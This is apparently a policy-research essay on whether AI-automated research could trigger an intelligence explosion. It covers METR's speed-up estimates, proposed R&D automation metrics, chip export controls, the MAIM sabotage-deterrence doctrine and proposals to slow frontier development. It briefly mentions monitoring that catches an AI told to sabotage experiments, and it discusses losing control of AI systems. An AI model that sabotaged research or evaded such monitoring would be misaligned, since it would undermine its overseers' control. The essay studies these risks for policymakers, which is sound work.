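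The result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. METR's finding favours the first account, but by much less than a factor of seven.

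Narayanan and Kapoor might also reject the 0.1 in the table, since a useful tool could double a laboratory's speed once without starting a feedback loop. If they put the probability at 0.35, the factor would be two. Both camps should therefore write down their probabilities before the next measurement arrives. They should also not count a rise in Anthropic's version of the capabilities index as evidence independent of METR's estimate, because that estimate relies on the index.

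### What laboratories could report

Alan Chan, the lead author of the paper on an intelligence explosion, had earlier worked with another group on how to detect one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics. Several concern oversight, such as how often monitoring catches an AI that has been told to sabotage an experiment. These matter more for the pace of research:

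- Compute efficiency measures how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same test score. If it needs half as much, efficiency has doubled.
- The distribution of compute shows how a company divides its chips between training, experiments, customers and its own AI agents. A shift from customers to internal agents suggests automation, whereas growth in both may only mean that the company is bigger.
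- The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing. It should rise as AI replaces staff, but it also rises when training runs get larger.
- Researcher time shows whether people have moved from writing code to directing and checking AI. Software could record this, though it would miss thinking done away from the screen.
- Permission lists show what AI may do without human approval, such as start a training run. Actual practice may be looser than the list.

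Compute efficiency is the most useful of these for the dispute because it measures the result of research. The others mostly measure how far the laboratory has adopted AI, and they could all rise without progress getting faster. But efficiency can also improve without raising the best possible score. The compute needed to reach 50% on a test may fall every year while the best possible score stays at 75%.

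Headcount is an imperfect measure of automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable just before full automation, so a company might hire more researchers as it approaches that point. They also warn that automating the last human task, such as choosing the direction of research, might speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the metrics.

Progress at constant compute would be the most direct test of a software-only explosion. A small public example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain. At that rate, the full speedup took almost three person-years of work. AI agents had contributed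 little by August 2026. Outsiders could see if agents began to find 1% gains for much less than $2,500 each, though methods that work on a tiny model may fail on a large one.

### Where research still needs people

The share of tasks that need human intervention is a good indicator if the tasks stay comparable. OpenAI's agents needed help with over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work, that share could stay the same while the agents improve. OpenAI would need to repeat a fixed set of tasks to separate the agents' improvement from the change in difficulty.

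In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that results from real work already contradict the fastest forecasts. The length of research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. This is important evidence for the second account, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic, the company that METR studied, has seen the same slower growth, because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

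Research judgement may explain part of the difference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success at such work is hard to check automatically, so progress in coding may not carry over to it. The first account would gain support if this weakness disappeared soon after coding was automated.

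The gap between internal and released models has become more important since 2025. Most researchers interviewed around the launch of GPT-5 for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought companies were only one release ahead of the public. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expected stronger reasons for secrecy once AI drove most research. By late 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training had ended in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Some of the wait may be ordinary testing, but a wait of the same length hides more progress as the pace increases. A three-month gap amounts to 3.5 points at 14 index points a year, and seven at twice that pace.

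### Ten signposts

The readings below are the latest public ones as of November 2026. The first is calculated from METR's estimates.

| Signpost | If AI research sets the pace | If adoption sets the pace | Who measures it | Latest reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up caused by AI | Passes 2 and keeps rising | Levels off after a single gain | METR, at Anthropic | About 1.7 | Uncertain, with most key evidence secret |
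| Public capabilities index | Steepens again | Stays steady or flattens | Epoch AI | About 14 points a year | Leaves out unreleased models |
| Progress at constant compute | Speeds up | Fades without more chips | Companies, and METR in the speedrun | Little AI contribution to the speedrun | Tiny models may mislead |
| Human intervention in research | Falls even on long tasks | Stays common on long tasks | OpenAI | Over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks | Tasks may get harder |
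| Length of real research tasks | Keeps up with benchmarks | Falls behind benchmarks | OpenAI; analysis by Naam | Growing more slowly than forecast | No comparable Anthropic data |
| Research judgement | Improves soon after coding | Lags for years | METR | No useful AI-designed evaluations | Depends on human opinion |
| Gap between internal and released models | Widens | Stays about one release | Companies; METR at Anthropic | Three unreleased Anthropic models | Safety delays also widen it |
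| Delay from release to classified use | Shrinks as models improve | Depends on staff, money and approvals | Defence ministries | Not public; the Pentagon's goal is 30 days | Deployment doesn't prove use |
| Adoption by firms | Jumps once AI can install itself | Rises gradually | US Census Bureau | 22% in July 2026 | Counts occasional use |
| Output per worker | Jumps soon after capability does | Rises after firms reorganise | METR and statistical agencies | Technical workers report gains of 1.4–2 times | Self-reports may be too high |

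The adoption signposts currently distinguish the accounts poorly, because the AI 2027 team also expects slow adoption before strong AGI. The way adoption responds to a better model would be more informative. Suppose the Pentagon's approval time fell from 12 months to two after a new model arrived, with no extra testers or rule changes. This would suggest that AI can do the work of its own adoption. If the time fell only after Congress paid for hundreds of engineers, the institutional adoption account would explain it better.

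Output per worker is hard to measure. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns against taking the size of these gains at face value. It also distinguishes between the gain on tasks people did before AI, the gain on the tasks they do now and the gain in total value. For example, a programmer might finish an old task ten times faster but add little total value if they spend the saved time on charts that nobody needs.

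An experiment can avoid some of this. In a pilot published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Because the task was fixed, participants could not switch to work that suited the better model. But a computer can easily measure success on this kind of task, so the result is weak evidence about work in a ministry or a hospital.

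### What outsiders cannot see

Only the companies know how they divide their chips, what their unreleased models score and how often people rescue failed AI research. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on an intelligence explosion, want to know how research spending is split among staff, experiments and AI agents, because better estimates of the returns to research effort depend on it. Outsiders can estimate total compute from public accounts and count researchers on LinkedIn, but neither source shows what happened inside an experiment.

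Companies have reason to keep these figures private, because a rival could learn a laboratory's resources and priorities from how it distributes its compute. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for their main training runs, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the industry. Such totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company.

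California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but a company can meet that requirement without publishing an automation rate. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

Outside evaluators can see more, but the company sets the conditions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had cut material from METR's assessment and whether important findings depended on it. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. The public gets an independent judgement but can't test it. A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether another team would reach the same conclusion.

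Defence ministries hold the corresponding data on adoption, including when a model reached a classified network, which units use it and how often it fails. Publishing individual dates might let an enemy work out how old a ministry's software is, so the ministry could instead give its auditors the full record and publish a yearly median delay. A figure from China would still not help much unless outsiders could check it.

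Because companies can keep their research secret, a year with few releases would not be strong evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. If the first account is right, companies may release less just as their research accelerates. But they may also hold models back for other reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety tests.

### Signs that look stronger than they are

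When models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores level off even if their abilities keep growing. This saturation can also make abilities appear to leap. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide enough to hide either a slowdown or a sharp acceleration, and new models may be released before METR can time people on longer tasks.

Employees' estimates of their own speedup are similarly unreliable. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

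Revenue rises under both accounts, because customers may pay for a tool that is improving quickly or for an old one they are slowly learning to use. A company giving up revenue to use its chips for internal research would be stronger evidence for the research account, although a chip shortage or a safety delay could also reduce revenue.

Company announcements need even more caution. OpenAI used its own definition of a research intern when it announced that one had arrived, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR studied it. A company in that position might benefit from appearing to improve quickly. But it might also understate automation to avoid regulation, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn.

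Purchase totals, like those for the PLA's contracts, do not show whether anyone relies on the product. A better sign of adoption would be a unit switching off its old system, which few organisations do while they are still experimenting.

### Acting before the clearest sign

The strongest evidence of an explosion would be several rounds of accelerating progress, but much of the explosion would be over by the time they had been observed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues call many of their metrics lagging indicators because they measure automation that has already happened. In the fast run of Chan and colleagues' growth model, the last four doublings of software quality take about three months in total, so a quarterly report could arrive after software had become 16 times better.

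Outside review has already taken longer than that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date. METR published this view 16 weeks later, on 5 November.

A company also needs to decide in advance how it will respond when a threshold is crossed. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that compresses two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into a single year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has not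 said what values of its automation metrics would trigger limits. Without such values, managers have to decide what counts as too much automation when the pressure to continue is greatest.

Chan and colleagues address the timing problem by asking governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Weak signs can then justify steps that are easy to undo. Suppose an official starts with odds of 1 to 9 in favour of the first account and sees three independent signs, each twice as likely under that account as under the second. The odds become 8 to 9, or about 47%. If a temporary measure imposes a burden of one unit and prevents ten units of harm when the danger is real, it is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. A permanent measure with the same benefit but a burden of eight units would need a probability above 80%.

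After the first sign, a government might ask for monthly figures. After the second, it could place an outside evaluator in the laboratory. A third might lead to a short pause in one type of automated research, which would end on a set date unless new evidence justified an extension. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning shows that a company can stop some work and restart it.

But a step that can officially be reversed may have lasting effects. A rival could use a pause to catch up, and an emergency reporting rule could become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it. After repeated false alarms, officials might also ignore the next one. These risks are a reason to start with measurement, which a government can expand before it has enough evidence to restrict research.

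## Preserving a lead or speeding up adoption

A government can start measuring AI research without knowing which account is right, but what it should fund and forbid depends on the answer. If AI research sets the pace, a small lead at the frontier could grow until rivals can no longer catch up, so the government should first try to preserve its lead through export controls, secure laboratories and secrecy. If institutions set the pace, a better model is worth little until people use it, so the government should first speed up adoption by putting available AI into use faster and more widely than its rivals do.

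### Keeping chips and models from rivals

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects that few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat them like enriched uranium, licensing every sale and sending inspectors to data centres. It also proposes updating the chips' built-in software so that a chip could estimate its location from signal delays and switch itself off in the wrong country. These measures are mainly meant to stop terrorists and small hostile states, though the smuggling route the paper describes runs through Singapore to China.

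Chips would matter even more in an intelligence explosion, because they limit the number of automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' growth equation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory with that ratio of chips start with equally good software, and progress is proportional to the number of researchers. If the American laboratory doubles its software quality in 4.5 months, the Chinese one would need six years to do the same.

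That advantage disappears if the Chinese laboratory can copy the American software. The most important thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues think an attacker would need only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most companies' AI projects.

A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but ChinaTalk notes that the company expects attackers to find ways around them.

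### Chip sales to China in 2026

The Trump administration loosened its chip controls and then tightened some of them within a year. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department then began judging applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to US customers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and they incurred a 25% tariff on the way.

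By May 2026, U.S. officials had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though the entries in the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed since January 2025 as a company linked to China's military, had permission to buy 150,000 chips (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*).

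Beijing also restricted H200 imports to push its companies towards Chinese processors. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. A day earlier, the administration had moved to block chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to serve Chinese companies remotely.

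Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export controls, had defended the sales in January as a way to strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Supporters of such sales often hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Beijing's restrictions make that hope less realistic. They are also weak evidence that China's leaders do not expect an intelligence explosion within months. A government that expected one would probably want every chip it could get, but Beijing may have other sources of computing power or distrust American hardware.

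### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on deterrence for rival states. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, it could lose control of the system and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others. Either prospect gives its rivals a reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

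Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the AI's training, openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Burying the data centre would offer only partial protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue that the threat of sabotage already exists and that governments should make it safer. They say each side should explain in advance how it would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that a rival does not attack a site that only serves customers.

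MAIM is meant to preserve a balance more than a lead, since it deters the leader from pulling too far ahead. It also conflicts with very tight security, because deterrence works only if rivals can see into a laboratory and damage it. An impenetrable American laboratory would give Beijing reason to fear the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this for data centres and suggest that governments agree not to fortify them. Companies would then need security that stops terrorists from stealing model weights but still lets foreign intelligence services watch, which is hard to engineer.

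A rival would also have to notice the attempt in time. The last four doublings in Chan and colleagues' fast run take about three months and require no new buildings that satellites could photograph. A government that can't tell what is happening might attack too late or target a harmless project. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action.

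Other RAND work suggests that such a standoff could be unstable. Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding repeated rounds or possible pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while adding shared dangers such as misaligned AI could make cooperation possible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

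If institutions set the pace, the case for sabotage is much weaker. A state would risk a war to stop a model that its rival's ministries and firms might need years to use.

### Using the AI that already exists

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House described slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, as a bigger obstacle to benefiting from AI than a lack of models or tools. It told federal agencies to give all employees whose work could benefit access to frontier language models and training in how to use them. It also planned to help American companies sell allies complete packages of chips, models and applications, so that those countries would build on American systems rather than Chinese ones. The president signed an order creating a programme for these exports on the day the plan was published.

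The plan combined both policies, because the administration also wanted stricter enforcement of chip controls and more use of location checks on chips.

CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* uses the early European car industry as an example to support the case for adoption. French and German manufacturers led in engineering, but high costs and a lack of good roads kept cars a niche product. Governments can build roads, and the equivalent for AI might be usable data and approved networks. Federal agencies are using more AI, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that this use is concentrated in a handful of large agencies. The Pentagon is also trying to speed up adoption by deploying new models within 30 days.

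Faster adoption also appeals to some people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond to AI-driven threats to human survival. For example, an agency that has never worked with AI would struggle to judge an AI lab's claim that its newest model is under control.

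Vaintrob also worries that if the government waits, officials might respond to a crisis by hurriedly connecting advanced systems to important work on which they had barely tested AI. Steady adoption now would make such a rush less likely. As a precaution, Vaintrob suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts and developing private or foreign substitutes for key government functions.

This argument recommends an adoption policy because research might move fast. Only the institutions that would have to respond to an intelligence explosion need to adopt AI sooner, not every shop and hospital. But adoption could also weaken those institutions. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* asks for more discussion of the danger that government becomes dependent on AI. The Pentagon's seven-month effort to remove Claude shows that government can become dependent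 even on a single supplier's model.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If AI progress stays steady and a ministry needs 15 months to put a new closed model into use, everyone will have access to an equally good open model about 11 months before the ministry can use the closed one, and its lead will already be gone.

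Whether a ministry with a four-month head start stays ahead of a foreign ministry depends on how quickly each adopts AI. If the first ministry needs 15 months and the foreign ministry, starting four months later with the open model, needs only ten, the foreign ministry finishes in month 14, one month ahead. If both need 15 months, the first ministry keeps its four-month lead. If AI progress is steady, cutting six months from a ministry's own adoption time therefore helps it more than delaying a rival by another two.

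If research runs ten times faster, the gap grows to about 40 months of today's progress, but this makes little difference to the ministry if it still needs 15 months to adopt the model. An intelligence agency or AI laboratory, however, might adopt it in one month and then have three months with that lead before anyone else has an equally good model. If it used those months to break into rival networks or build the next generation of AI, the advantage might last.

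| User | Time to adopt | Exclusive use before an equal open model appears | Gap at today's pace | Gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory or intelligence agency | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months of progress | 40 months of today's progress |
| Ministry | 15 months | None | 4 months of progress | 40 months of today's progress |

The calculation assumes that followers stay four calendar months behind as research accelerates. If they automated their own research equally well, they might instead stay a fixed amount of progress behind, and the gap would shrink to about 12 days. If leading companies stopped releasing models, followers would have less to learn from and the gap could grow. The value of a lead therefore depends on both how fast the leader moves and how followers catch up. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly distinguishes between temporary gains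 from being first and advantages that reinforce themselves.

The open-model gap is also only an indirect measure of a national lead. American companies publish open models too, and the comparison leaves out unreleased closed models. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI puts Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier on average. ChinaTalk's own estimate adds two months because American companies tend to hold back their best models for longer. If progress were ten times faster, a seven-month gap would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. None of these gaps measures how well either country uses AI.

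### Where the two policies conflict

Some measures serve one policy at the other's expense, while others help both.

| Measure | Effect on preserving a lead | Effect on speeding up adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips abroad | Rivals can run more automated researchers | More countries use American systems |
| Publishing open models | Rivals can copy the work | Firms and agencies can adapt a model cheaply |
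| Keeping new models secret | Spies and distillers learn less | Users cannot start learning to work with them |
| Securing laboratories and networks | Weights are harder to steal | Agencies can use AI for sensitive work |
| Hiring people to test models | Officials notice dangerous capabilities sooner | Officials learn which models are reliable |
| Training technical staff | Government can supervise laboratories | Agencies can connect AI to their own systems |

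The table simplifies the conflict over chips, which are needed to use AI as well as to develop it. Export controls can therefore slow a rival's adoption too. But they also cost the exporting country some sales, and may push other countries to look for another supplier. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on foreign data centres might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, because it has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill. While chips are this scarce, the United States can restrict exports at little immediate cost.

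Open models could help a defence ministry that wants to avoid another dispute like the one with Anthropic, because a supplier can't withdraw a model that the ministry runs on its own computers. But the ministry's enemies can download the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it could help attackers cause a catastrophe. A general model may do both, for example by finding a flaw that a software company can patch and a criminal can exploit.

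Of the ways to preserve a lead, secrecy slows adoption most directly. A company that keeps a model inside its laboratory denies it to Chinese competitors, but also to hospitals, government testers and the people who defend networks. Giving such users limited access would reduce the problem, though each additional user gives spies another way to reach the model.

The shared measures are a better place to start because officials can adopt them without first settling the dispute about pace. Staff are probably the scarcest resource, judging by the Pentagon's unfilled oversight posts. A skilled tester could check a logistics model one month and help investigate a laboratory's claims the next. This work also needs funding, because an agency that spends its whole budget on new models may have nobody to test them.

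### Slowing the frontier

Some AI developers and forecasters want to slow frontier AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with China.

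Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to make their models safer. He doesn't want China to overtake the United States, so he proposes combining slower development with stricter chip controls and stronger protection against theft and distillation.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now bars a newly trained frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

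In Chan and colleagues' fast run, nine doublings of software quality take 17 months. If every doubling needed a new model and all research stopped during each wait, a 60-day wait would add about 18 months, a 90-day wait about 27, and Anthropic's present 14-day wait only about four. The real delay would be shorter, because research could continue with older models and one new model might bring several doublings. Even so, a fixed wait would slow an accelerating laboratory more and more, but it would barely affect a hospital that needs three years to adopt a tool.

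Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan relies too much on the regulator and lets established companies write the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz criticises it from the opposite side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do so.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, argues that compliance with limits on AI development would be hard to check. Cold War treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count them, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the laboratories might solve this at home, but a treaty with China would require them in Chinese laboratories too.

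A slowdown might reduce the American lead less than people assume. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American advances. If American companies withheld models for another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to copy, so the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. That estimate relies partly on each gain in capability continuing to require many times more computing power. In an intelligence explosion, giving up chips could reduce the lead much more, because the chips would also run automated researchers.

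The AI Futures Project goes further than Amodei. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. A reader commenting on the announcement doubts that political leaders will see AI this way by 2028, and asks why the US government wouldn't simply take over the companies. In a later post, *How to pace the US frontier*, the group suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better, although its scenario starts with international coordination.

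The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump assumes that being first brings a decisive advantage, as it might if AI research sets the pace. But a slowdown would also be most useful in a very fast intelligence explosion, because institutions would have the least time to respond. Amodei and Trump draw opposite conclusions from a similar belief because they differ in how much they fear losing control of AI compared with losing to China.

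### Preparing for either pace

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for AGI without trying to win an all-out race or slow one down. Frelinger and Mueller think such a race is dangerous because each side expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. They want to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however it develops, and give leaders as many options as possible.

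The argument for resilient AI infrastructure draws on the Cold War, when weapons that could survive a first strike helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry by making striking first less attractive. Resilient infrastructure might have a similar effect. It would also weaken MAIM, since Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres to remain vulnerable, so a government can't fully adopt both strategies. Resilience seems safer because it doesn't require a rival to recognise an intelligence explosion correctly and respond with just enough force.

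Resilience is useful whether AGI changes society quickly or slowly. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted backup systems for water, finance and hospitals, which would limit the damage from an AI attack next year or an ordinary failure in 20 years. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) likewise wants resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy.

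Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is weakest against the fastest intelligence explosion. If a rival made several years' worth of progress in a few months, the United States might be unable to develop countermeasures in time, and backups would protect it only from attacks that planners had foreseen. The strategy would still leave the country better prepared than if it had raced and lost, but a president who considered such an explosion likely would have a stronger reason to seek limits on automated research before the explosion began.
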